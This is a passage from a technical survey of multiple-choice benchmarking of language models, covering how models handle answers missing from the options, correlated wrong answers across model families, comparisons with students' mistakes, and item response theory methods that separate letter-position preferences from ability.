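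| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 23 |

A model that could not tell whether the answer was missing would have the same figure in both columns. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-72B have similar figures in both, although Qwen picked "none" about twice as often as Gemma. The larger DeepSeek model rarely picked "none" wrongly, but failed to pick it in 42% of the cases where it was correct.

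*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) describes models that calculated the correct answer, did not find it among the options, and kept recalculating until they reached one of the listed numbers. Gemma misused the "something else" option in about 29% of its multiple-choice replies and Llama in about 14%. A low score on these questions therefore doesn't always mean that the model couldn't solve them.

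More recent models differ greatly. Eltahir and colleagues removed the answers to two of every five QuALITY questions. In the pooled version, the instructions allowed the model to answer "none". In the ordinary version, each question had "none of these" as a printed option. These are the percentages of wrong decisions:

| Model | Pooled: answered although the answer was missing | Printed "none": answered although the answer was missing | Printed "none": chose "none" although the answer was there |
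|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7 | 10.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8 | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8 | 24.2 | 16.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 67.7 | 33.7 | 13.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2 | 55.3 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3 | 52.2 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8 | 45.7 | 18.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7 | 44.0 | 13.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.3 | 51.5 | 13.6 |

Size made little difference within a family, but newer Gemini and Gemma models did better than older or smaller ones. Accuracy did not reliably predict how often a model answered impossible questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were almost equally accurate on the pooled questions that still had an answer, but Flash-Lite answered far more of the questions that had none. Every model answered fewer impossible questions when "none" was printed. The pooled list also contained many more plausible options, so printing the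 word may not account for the whole difference. All the models answered directly, and thinking first might have helped them notice that an answer was missing.

### Is elimination a legitimate skill?

Balepur and colleagues argue that answering correctly without seeing the question is not always a flaw. Ruling out a false statement about spiders takes knowledge of spiders, and pupils with partial knowledge rule out options in the same way in school exams. Raman and colleagues object that people who use a model rarely give it a list of possible answers, so a score that depends on having such a list overstates what the model can do for them. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns using a score to measure what a model knows, and the second concerns using it to predict how well the model will serve its users.

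If the score is meant to show that a model knows something about a subject, using that knowledge to eliminate options should count. In the example, knowing that a negative number has a negative cube is mathematical knowledge. Working backward should also count if the task is to check proposed solutions. But neither method shows that the model could have found 13 by itself. Anyone who took the score on the news questions as a measure of finding answers without options would have expected 87% and got about 70%.

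Elimination affects comparisons between models only if some gain more from it than others. In the news experiment, the models ranked the same in both formats. On QuALITY, however, gpt-oss-120b scored 3.5 points higher than Gemma 3 12B with ordinary options and 2.1 points lower with pooled ones.

Relying on cues unrelated to the subject is harder to defend. One ARC question asked which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only object not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer, the model picked the bottle.

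The same exam mark can also reflect less ability in a model than in a person. A person who can rule out three wrong diagnoses has usually learned to make a diagnosis, and examiners set pass marks with such people in mind. A model may be much better at judging a list than at producing an answer. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of claims that models are ready for clinical work because they do well on medical exams, calling a single accuracy score a poor proxy for competence. A doctor's shortlist, unlike an exam question, may not contain the right diagnosis, and a model that always picks the most plausible entry would then confidently give a wrong one.

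## Do different models choose the same wrong answers?

A distractor that looks plausible to one model may look plausible to others too. To find out whether it does, researchers have to set aside the questions that the models got right. Accurate models give the same answer most of the time simply because both are correct. Two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors agree on at least 81% of questions (0.9 × 0.9), while two with 50% accuracy may agree on little more than 25%. A better measure uses only the questions that both models missed:

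agreement on errors = questions with the same wrong answer / questions both models got wrong

If two models both miss a question with k options and each picks one of the k − 1 distractors at random, they match with probability 1/(k − 1), which is 33% for four options and 11% for ten. This holds only if the distractors are equally attractive. Suppose 60% of the models that miss the barometer question choose "temperature", 30% choose "humidity" and 10% choose "speed". Two unrelated models from this group match with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. Unequal distractors always raise the probability of a match, so agreement above 1/(k − 1) doesn't prove that two models have anything special in common. A shared letter preference could also raise it, although Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, traced most of that effect among 24 models to one small model.

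### Thirty-seven models on MMLU-Pro

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), an early study of whether models choose the same wrong answers, uses the published MMLU-Pro answers of 37 models. For each pair of models, Bradley took the questions both had missed, compared the number of matching answers with the number expected from random choice, and expressed the difference as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the expected value. The lowest z-score was 2.97 and the median was 13.15.

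A z-score of 13 sounds enormous, but it depends on the number of shared errors (n) as well as on the rate of agreement:

agreement = p + z × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The median number of shared errors per pair was about 4,592. With ten options, p is 1/9, and a z-score of 13.15 corresponds to 0.111 + 13.15 × 0.0046, or about 17%. A typical pair therefore gave the same wrong answer on roughly 17% of its shared errors instead of the expected 11%, or about 790 times instead of 510. These figures are approximate because some questions have fewer than ten options and the pair with the median z-score need not have the median number of errors. The large z-score makes chance a very poor explanation for the agreement, but the agreement itself is modest. The pair with the fewest shared errors, 994, would need to agree on 24% of them to get the same z-score.

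Bradley then grouped the models by their z-scores. Anthropic's models formed one cluster, the larger Llama models another and the smaller Llama models a third. Proprietary and open models were also broadly separated. Accurate models have fewer shared errors and so get lower z-scores for the same rate of agreement, which may have contributed to that separation. A different clustering method gave less distinct groups, and Bradley advises against reading much into the details. Llama 3 70B Instruct differed from every other model, including its own base version and its successor, so family membership did not reliably predict which models were similar.

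On 160 of the questions, all 37 models chose a wrong answer. The share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer on these questions ranged from about 23%, which is what Bradley expected from random choice, to 100%. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer. Six of the seven were faulty, with either a wrong key or more than one correct option, and the models agreed on those six because their answer was right, or at least not wrong.

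### Agreement among hundreds of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, presented at ICML, measured agreement on errors directly. They used the published answers from two leaderboards, one run by Stanford and one by Hugging Face:

| | Stanford (HELM) | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Options per question | 4 | 3 to 10 |
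| Agreement if models chose distractors at random | 33% | 12.7% |
| Average agreement on errors | 60% | 42.3% |
| Pairs that agreed more than random choice would | 97.5% | 100% |

Some pairs almost always chose the same wrong answer when both models were wrong. Two Llama models did so 97% of the time; Meta had built one by adding image input to a language model like the other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

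A regression was used to estimate how the characteristics of a pair of models affect their agreement, meaning how often they choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the Hugging Face data, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On the Stanford data, the developer effect was only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. According to the regression, two models of average accuracy from different developers agree on about 60% of their shared errors. The figure is about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. Accuracy had a weaker effect on the Hugging Face data.

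The 42% agreement on the Hugging Face leaderboard is far above the 17% implied by Bradley's median z-score, though both use MMLU-Pro questions. Related models explain little of this gap, because the regression gives about 40% even for pairs with different developers and architectures. Bradley used answers from the makers of MMLU-Pro, whose parser picked an option at random when it couldn't read a reply, and this pushes agreement towards chance. But random picks would have to make up more than half of the recorded errors to explain the whole gap, which is unlikely. The two sets of models and the ways of obtaining their answers also differ, so neither percentage holds for MMLU-Pro in general.

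### A measure that adjusts for chance

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA, for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement". It uses all the questions, including those that one or both models got right, and the probability each model gives to every option:

observed = average over questions of Σ P₁(option) × P₂(option)

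expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as two independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose both models give the correct option an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions. The expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is 0.12/0.48, or 0.25.

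Unlike CAPA, an older measure called error consistency compares only which questions each model got right, so it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. CAPA also takes account of near ties, which Kim and colleagues' measure does not. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top choices differ although their probabilities are almost the same. Their observed agreement is 0.50, close to the 0.51 for a pair with the same top choice, where one model gives 99% and 1% and the other 51% and 49%. A drawback is that two identical models also score only 0.50 if both split their probability about evenly between the two options, so CAPA partly reflects how confident the models are.

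Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on MMLU-Pro and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models had more similar errors, which fits Kim and colleagues' result. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

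CAPA's expected agreement still assumes that all distractors are equally attractive. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested this assumption with 38 models that answered each question five times. The wrong answers of different models matched up to 3.2 times as often as the rate of 1/(k − 1) that the assumption predicts. Tieman and Markou therefore estimate each pair's chance of a match from the wrong answers that the other 36 models gave to the same questions. Their measure and CAPA ranked the pairs in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 1.00 on eight tests, but CAPA's values were higher. CAPA can therefore identify the most similar pairs, but it overstates their similarity because it includes matches that occur when a distractor is attractive to models in general.

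### Does a second model family help?

People who combine several models often choose them from different families, hoping they will make different mistakes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 MMLU-Pro questions. All 15 missed the same six questions, or 3%. Bradley's 160 questions were a smaller share of the full test, 1.3%, but Chen's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 6.4%, so the share may not have changed. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.40 within a family and 0.38 across families. On a mixture of easier tests, it was 0.53 and 0.46. These figures measure whether the models missed the same questions, not whether they chose the same wrong answer.

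With true-or-false questions there is no difference, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied such questions with 15 open models from five families. The share of false claims that both models accept depends on their individual error rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation r between their errors:

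share both accept = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them when they used a simple classifier to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, these correlations imply that both models in a pair accept 9.8% of false claims when they come from the same family and 8.2% when they don't. The measured share fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A partner from another family is therefore a small improvement at best, and a more accurate partner may help more.

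A majority vote cannot correct an error that most of the voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among them was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Part of the gap between the vote and the best model would have occurred without shared errors, because the weaker models' votes counted as much as the best model's. But the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

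That 87% may not be comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%. Researchers often report the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular distractor, which is higher than the share of model pairs that choose the same wrong answer. If three models miss a question and two of them agree, 67% of the wrong answers are on the most popular distractor, but only one of the three pairs matches. The share expected by chance is also higher. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of how well 14 models understand proverbs, gives 33% as the share when errors are spread evenly across three distractors, and treats more than 50% on its Amharic questions as evidence of shared weaknesses. But if ten models pick among three distractors at random, the most popular one gets 49% of the choices on average. The Amharic result, where the models' accuracy was close to chance, is therefore weak evidence of shared errors.

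### Do models make the same mistakes as students?

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared models with students on 3,202 four-option questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. At least 50 students had answered each question. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, and whenever a model was wrong, they checked whether it had chosen the distractor that was most popular with students. These are some of the results, where random choice among the distractors would give 33%:

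| Model | Errors when choosing a letter | Most popular distractor, choosing a letter | Most popular distractor, scoring option texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1,781 | 51.6% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,887 | 49.2% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 794 | 56.5% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,259 | 51.4% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 747 | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 435 | 59.3% | 42.6% |

The models' choices were more like students' when the models could compare the options and choose a letter than when the evaluator scored each option's text separately. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because students compare options too. Text scores also depend on an option's length and wording, which may hide any similarity.

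Individual students who answer a question wrong do not always choose the most popular distractor either. In an example that Liu and colleagues use to explain their method, 30% of students choose one distractor, 20% another and 15% the third, so 46% of the students who get the question wrong (30/65) choose the most popular one. If the real questions are similar, the models' figure of 50 to 60% is about the same as a typical student's, or slightly higher. The larger models' higher figures don't necessarily mean that they think more like students, because they missed far fewer questions, and those may be the ones with an especially tempting distractor.

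Models are not clearly better when they try to predict students' mistakes. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), the best model identified the most popular of three wrong answers 50.3% of the time. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) had models play students of varying mathematical ability. The simulated students' most popular wrong answer matched that of real students on only 31 to 47% of the questions.

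A wrong answer that seems to reveal a misconception can come from a question's wording. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compares three models with 267 first-year physics students on questions about relative motion. GPT-5.2 consistently missed one question because of the word "comoving" in the English translation. The researchers replaced that word with "attached" and used only the new answers.

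### Different kinds of error

Two models that choose the same distractor may have made different mistakes, because a wrong option often does not reveal the mistake behind it. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) try to describe the mistakes themselves. They give a language model the question, the wrong reply, any reference answer and, where possible, correct replies from other models. This model lists the steps a correct solution needs, checks the wrong reply against them and gives the first major error a short label. It then groups the labels into broader categories and assigns each error to one of them.

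Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this method to about 7,000 errors by 83 models on 35 sets of tasks, many of which were not multiple choice. They produced ErrorAtlas, a list of 17 types of error. The most common type was faulty logical reasoning, followed by leaving out something the task required and by calculation errors. Choosing the wrong option or label, sometimes after finding the right solution, was ninth on the list.

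ErrorAtlas reports that different model versions and families have distinct error profiles, and suggests that developers use these profiles to find out what a new version does worse than the old one. The profiles of individual models are less certain than the overall list of error categories, because the 7,000 errors average 84 per model, or about five per category. The profiles also depend on the judgement of the language model that labels the errors. The method needs replies with some visible reasoning, so it is of little use for a model that answers with a single letter.

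### Why do models share errors?

There are three main explanations for matching wrong answers, and they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Which models should agree? | What should change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| The key is wrong | Nearly all, and accurate models most of all | Correcting the key turns the shared error into a correct answer |
| One distractor is especially persuasive | Unrelated models, and often people too | Replacing that distractor reduces agreement |
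| The models learned from the same data | Mainly models with overlapping training data | Removing the options leaves the shared error in place |

Wrong answer keys probably explain many of the cases in which almost all models agree. Bradley's six faulty questions are one example, and statistics exams provide another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked every multiple-choice question in three statistics exams that no more than one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none in the other two exams, where the flagged questions were difficult or depended on an image. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), up to three models that accept images all chose the same option instead of the key on 134 of 1,500 questions. Those questions are only candidates for correction, because three models can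 easily share a real mistake.

Wrong keys could also contribute to the higher agreement among accurate models. Suppose 2 of 100 questions have a wrong key and all models choose the correct option on those two. Suppose also that any pair agrees on 40% of its real shared errors. A weak pair with 20 recorded shared errors agrees on 2 + 0.4 × 18 = 9.2 of them, or 46%. A strong pair with five recorded shared errors agrees on 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.2, or 64%. The strong models look more alike even though their real mistakes are no more similar. However, wrong keys cannot explain most shared errors on MMLU-Pro, because the median pair in Bradley's data missed more than a third of the test together.

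Persuasive distractors explain why models from unrelated developers agree on wrong answers, and why they often choose the same distractor as students. On the image questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option in 64 to 74% of cases. The figure was only 26 to 27% when the researchers shuffled the data to compare each model's answer with the other model's answer to a different question. Shuffling leaves each model's letter preferences intact, so the agreement must depend mainly on the content of the question and its options. Bradley also found that a model can consistently choose one wrong option wherever it appears in the list. He gave GPT-4o nine reading questions without their passages, 1,200 times each and with the options in random order. On three of them, it chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time.

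But a persuasive distractor should attract all models of similar ability to a similar extent, whoever developed them, so it doesn't explain the extra agreement between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. Shared training data is an obvious alternative explanation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that large training sets contain many factual errors, which models may reproduce. Models are also similar in what they treat as a plausible wrong answer. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026), distractors written by several models resembled one another more than they resembled distractors written by people. The Qwen models' distractors were the most alike, which the researchers attribute to shared training data.

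Tieman and Markou found a related pattern in ordinary writing. They measured how well two models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts could be compressed together, after correcting for length and the characters used. Pairs whose writing had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Each pair's baseline already accounts for how attractive individual distractors are, so this suggests a cause that the two models have in common, which could be training data, architecture, later training or one model imitating the other.

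When models make the same error without seeing any options, it is stronger evidence that they learned the same mistake, because no distractor can have suggested it. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 GPQA problems that they had to answer in their own words. Two of these were marking mistakes. In another, which concerned an absorption line in space, all four models named the well-known 21-centimetre line of hydrogen, but the reference answer was the cold gas between the stars. The models had apparently learned the same association. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models can agree on a wrong answer even when they seem confident.

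Models that share training data can still make different errors. In *CGBench* (2025), models assigned codes to evidence from clinical genetics. The most accurate models tended to succeed on the same cases, but when models were wrong, they usually gave very different answers. Similar models may therefore agree on a wrong answer only when it reflects a familiar misconception or is a tempting distractor.

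## Can a model's answer preferences be separated from its ability?

If most models choose "temperature" on the barometer question, the distractor is probably tempting. But a model that chooses D on question after question, while other models of similar accuracy spread their answers, probably favours D. Researchers can therefore detect a model's answer preferences by comparing models on the same questions, without moving any options. They can also move the options and check whether the model's choices follow the letter. In 2026 researchers tried both approaches using item response theory, a branch of statistics used in admission tests such as the GRE.

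### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A score of 70% on an easy test may reflect less ability than 50% on a hard one. Item response theory deals with this by estimating an ability for each test taker and a difficulty for each question from the full table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, only the gap between the two matters:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

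A test taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher and to 88% if it is two units higher, and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. Plotted against ability, these chances form an S-shaped logistic curve. The scale has no natural zero. Segado, Adair and colleagues (2025) explain in *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data* that adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so statisticians usually set the average ability to 0.

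Some questions separate strong from weak test takers better than others, so a more flexible version multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by a number for each question, called its discrimination. Test takers one unit below and one unit above a question's difficulty have a 38% and 62% chance of answering correctly when its discrimination is 0.5, and an 8% and 92% chance when it is 2.5.

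For multiple-choice tests, statisticians often add a floor to the curve that relates ability to the chance of a correct answer, such as 25% for four options, because a weak test taker sometimes guesses right. A letter preference breaks this assumption because the floor then depends on which letter is correct. A model that always guesses A has a floor of 100% on questions whose correct answer is A and 0% on all the others. An analysis that uses only right and wrong answers cannot distinguish this preference from real knowledge of the questions whose correct answer is A.

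### A curve for every option

Right-or-wrong scoring also treats all distractors alike, although some are more nearly correct than others. *Same Test, Better Scores*, a study of online recruitment tests, gives the example of a puzzle in which a series follows three rules. Someone who picks a distractor that obeys two of the rules has probably understood more than someone whose choice obeys only one.

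In 1972, Bock, in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability*, proposed a way to use this information, now known as the nominal response model. It gives each option a slope and an intercept:

utility(option) = slope × ability + intercept

P(option) = exp(utility of that option) / sum of exp(utility) over all options

The intercept represents how attractive the option is to a test taker of average ability, and the slope represents how its appeal changes with ability, compared with the other options. Penfield (2014), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Polytomous Item Response Theory Models*, illustrates this with a four-option question. The key has a slope and intercept of 0. The distractors have slopes of −1.5, −2.0 and −1.5 and intercepts of 0, 0 and −1. These values produce the following percentages:

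| Ability | Key | Distractor 1 | Distractor 2 | Distractor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 24 | 66 | 9 |
| −1 | 7 | 31 | 51 | 11 |
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 11 |
| 1 | 69 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 92 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Weak test takers strongly prefer distractor 2 to distractor 1, while stronger ones who get the question wrong slightly prefer distractor 1. Someone who picks distractor 2 is therefore probably weaker than someone who picks distractor 1, though neither gets any points.

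The top row also shows a flaw in the nominal response model. The model gives a very weak test taker a 1% chance of answering correctly, when blind guessing would give 25%. Penfield lists this lack of a guessing floor as a drawback of using the model for multiple-choice tests, and later versions add one.

When Bock applied the method to twenty vocabulary questions, it measured ability much more precisely for people below the median and about equally well for people above it. This is expected, since strong test takers choose few distractors.

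### Three additions for language models

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, adapted Bock's method to language models. A human examinee leaves one mark per question, but a language model gives a probability to every answer letter, and their LLM Nominal Response Model uses all of these probabilities. It also adds three terms for behaviour that ability alone would not explain. Two of them enter the utility directly:

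utility(option) = sharpness × (slope × ability + intercept + position preference)

The position preference is a set of numbers for each language model, one for each place in the list, and stays the same for every question. Suppose that on a three-option question, the slope, ability and intercept together give A, B and C the content utilities in the first row below. The example then adds a preference for A:

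| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content utility | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Probability from content alone | 36% | 49% | 15% |
| Position preference | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Content plus position | 0.8 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
| Resulting probability | 57% | 35% | 9% |

The preference moves the choice from B to A. Adding numbers inside an exponential multiplies the probabilities, so the preference acts as the prior that Zheng and colleagues described, with values of 55% for A, 25% for B and 20% for C.

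Sharpness is a positive number for each language model that measures how confidently it expresses its preferences. In the example, a sharpness of 2 would turn the last row into 72%, 26% and 2%, and a sharpness of 0.5 would turn it into 46%, 36% and 18%. Sharpness never changes the order of the options. Two models may rank the options identically on every question while one gives its top option 95% and the other 60%. Without a sharpness term, that difference in confidence might look like a difference in ability.

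The remaining addition is a fallback for questions that are too hard for the model. Each language model has a further set of preferences for places in the list, and a weight between 0 and 1 determines how much they count:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w + κ × (difficulty − ability))))

final utility = (1 − weight) × utility + weight × fallback preference

The constants w and κ are the same for all models and questions. If w is 0 and κ is 1, the weight is about 0.2 when a question is 1.4 units easier than the model's ability and about 0.8 when it is 1.4 units harder. Suppose the model in the example has a sharpness of 1 and fallback preferences of −0.5 for A, −0.5 for B and +1.0 for C. At a weight of 0.2, it still favours A, which gets 51%, while B gets 34% and C gets 15%. At a weight of 0.8, it favours C, which gets 54%. A model can therefore have one answer preference on questions near its ability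 and another on questions far above it.

All of these numbers come from a single run with the options in their usual order. This is possible because each question's slopes and intercepts are the same for all language models, and each model's position preferences are the same for all questions. If a model assigns A more probability than other models do on thousands of different questions, the best-fitting explanation is a preference for A.

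### Does the richer description work?

Fei and colleagues fitted the formula to 189 language models and 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Each question had two to ten options. The openly available models ranged from 70 million to 235 billion parameters, and the set also included recent models such as DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Kimi-K2.6.

To test the formula, they repeatedly hid a fifth of the model-question pairs, fitted it to the rest and predicted the hidden results. The table shows how often the predictions were correct, in per cent, both for whether a model was right and for which option it favoured:

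| Method | Right or wrong | Favoured option |
|---|---|---|
| Full LLM version | 83.95 | 70.70 |
| Without position preference | 83.82 | 70.56 |
| Without fallback | 83.80 | 70.54 |
| Without sharpness | 83.83 | 70.42 |
| Bock's version, fitted to top choices | 81.49 | 66.98 |
| Bock's version, fitted to all probabilities | 81.61 | 65.67 |
| Best right-or-wrong method | 82.32 | 64.27 |

The full version predicts the favoured option almost 4 points better than the best form of Bock's. But removing the position preference makes these predictions only 0.14 points worse. Ali concludes that this term adds little, based on the similarly small loss in the right-or-wrong column.

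That may underestimate position preferences. The fallback term also contains a preference for each place in the list, so it can partly compensate when the position term is removed. The table gives weak evidence of this. Removing any one of the three additions lowers the score by less than 0.3 points, but removing all three, which leaves Bock's version fitted to all probabilities, lowers it by 5 points. Fei and colleagues did not report a version that keeps sharpness and drops both sets of position preferences, which would show how much they matter together. A position preference also changes the predicted choice only on close questions, so strong preferences in a few models could have little effect on an average over 189 models.

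The ability estimates agree well with scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to their own prompts and vote for the better one. For the 48 models that also appeared there, the rank correlation with Arena scores was 0.920 for the new estimates, 0.885 for the best right-or-wrong method and 0.866 for plain accuracy. Bock's unmodified version did worse than plain accuracy, with 0.831 when fitted to top choices and 0.766 when fitted to all probabilities. Using the full probabilities thus seems to distort the ability estimates unless the formula also accounts for habits and confidence. However, Arena voters have stylistic preferences, so a higher correlation does not prove that the estimates are closer to what models know.

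Fei and colleagues also report that knowing which option a model chose gives 101% more statistical information about its ability than knowing only whether it was right. The uncertainty of an ability estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the total information, so doubling the information per question would allow a test half as long with the same precision. The gain depends heavily on ability. In Penfield's example, knowing which wrong option was chosen adds about 3% for a test taker with an ability of 1, 7% at 0, 28% at −1 and 138% at −2.

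The 101% is open to doubt. García-Pérez (2014), in *Multiple-Choice Tests*, compared Bock's version with a right-or-wrong method on a real test and found the same kind of advantage, but his simulations indicated that the advantage was an artefact. He concluded that the nominal response model is structurally unsuited to multiple-choice questions. His objection may apply to Fei and colleagues' figure, because they calculated it from the nominal part of their formula, without the fallback.

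The predictions of hidden answers do not depend on this calculation, and they show that distractors carry some information. Another test also shows this. Fei and colleagues estimated the abilities of new models from their wrong answers alone, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.943 with the ranking from complete answers. That agreement may partly reflect stronger models making their mistakes on harder questions. The ranking from right-or-wrong records alone had a higher correlation, 0.979.

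All the data are probabilities of the first answer letter, measured without chain of thought, so the estimated preferences may not hold for a model that reasons before it answers. Some providers reveal only the 20 most probable tokens, and for their models Fei and colleagues recorded a probability of zero for any missing letter.

The formula also gives each model a single ability, so a model that is good at law and poor at mathematics gets one number in between. It cannot represent a misconception that affects only certain questions. Segado and colleagues allowed several dimensions when they analysed about 10,000 students' answers to a physics test. They found 14 dimensions, one of which closely followed the total score. They examined two of the others in detail, and both matched known misconceptions about mechanics.

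### Moving the options instead

Psychologists have a similar problem with questionnaires. A person who agrees with "I am talkative" may be talkative or may agree with most statements, so a good questionnaire also includes a reversed statement such as "I am quiet". Suppose someone rates their agreement with "I am talkative" as 5 and with "I am quiet" as 4, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average, 4.5, is well above the midpoint of 3, which points to a habit of agreeing. The difference of 1 indicates only slight talkativeness. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) applies this logic to language models.

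Rotating a question's options changes the correct letter but not the knowledge the question requires. Ali had 24 open models from ten families answer 500 MMLU questions directly, four times each. The options moved along by one letter each time, so every correct answer appeared once at each of A, B, C and D. For each rotation, Ali recorded only whether each answer was right, in a table with a row for each model and a column for each question.

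If two questions require the same knowledge, the same models should get both right, and their columns will be correlated. Ali calculated this correlation for every pair of questions and then the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. Each eigenvalue measures the strength of one pattern in which questions are answered right or wrong together. For example, if 100 questions all have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. If they were unrelated and the number of models were very large, every eigenvalue would be close to 1. Each pattern also has a loading for each question, which shows how strongly the question belongs to the pattern and in which direction.

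The strongest pattern was overall ability, and the models' scores on it had a correlation of 0.94 with their accuracy. The second-strongest pattern had an eigenvalue of 49.9, based on the 460 questions that some models got right and others got wrong. With only 24 models, chance also produces large eigenvalues, and the 23 that can differ from zero average 20. Ali therefore simulated models that differ in a single ability and sometimes guess. The observed 49.9 was higher than the second eigenvalue in 99% of the simulations.

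This pattern followed the answer letters, though an analyst might mistake it for a second kind of knowledge that some models have and others lack. A model's position on it correlated at 0.76 with how often the model answered A and at −0.90 with how often it answered D. The rotations confirmed this. When a question's correct answer moved from B to C, its loading became similar to those of questions whose answer had previously been C. Across the three rotations, questions' new loadings correlated at 0.60 to 0.64 with the earlier loadings for the new letter, and at −0.06 to 0.16 with the questions' own earlier loadings.

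The table of right and wrong answers contains no letters, so the pattern must arise indirectly. A model that almost always answers A is right when the correct answer is A and wrong on most other questions, which makes the questions with answer A look related.

Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, the least accurate of the 24 models, answered A 81% of the time in the original order, and Ali estimates that A accounted for 90% of its guesses. When the correct answer was at any other letter, it did worse than random guessing. Removing it lowered the second eigenvalue from 49.9 to 35.0, while removing any other single model left the eigenvalue between 47.1 and 52.4. Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B had the next strongest preferences, answering D 58% and 56% of the time. None of the other 21 models gave any letter more than 35% of the time.

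Some structure remained without Llama-3.2-1B, including a weaker grouping by letter, but most of the pattern that the 24 models seemed to share came from the unusual behavior of this one very small model. Ali looked for the model responsible only after seeing the pattern, but the gap between Llama-3.2-1B and the others is too wide for this to matter much. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model answered it correctly in every rotation, the second eigenvalue was no longer unusual.

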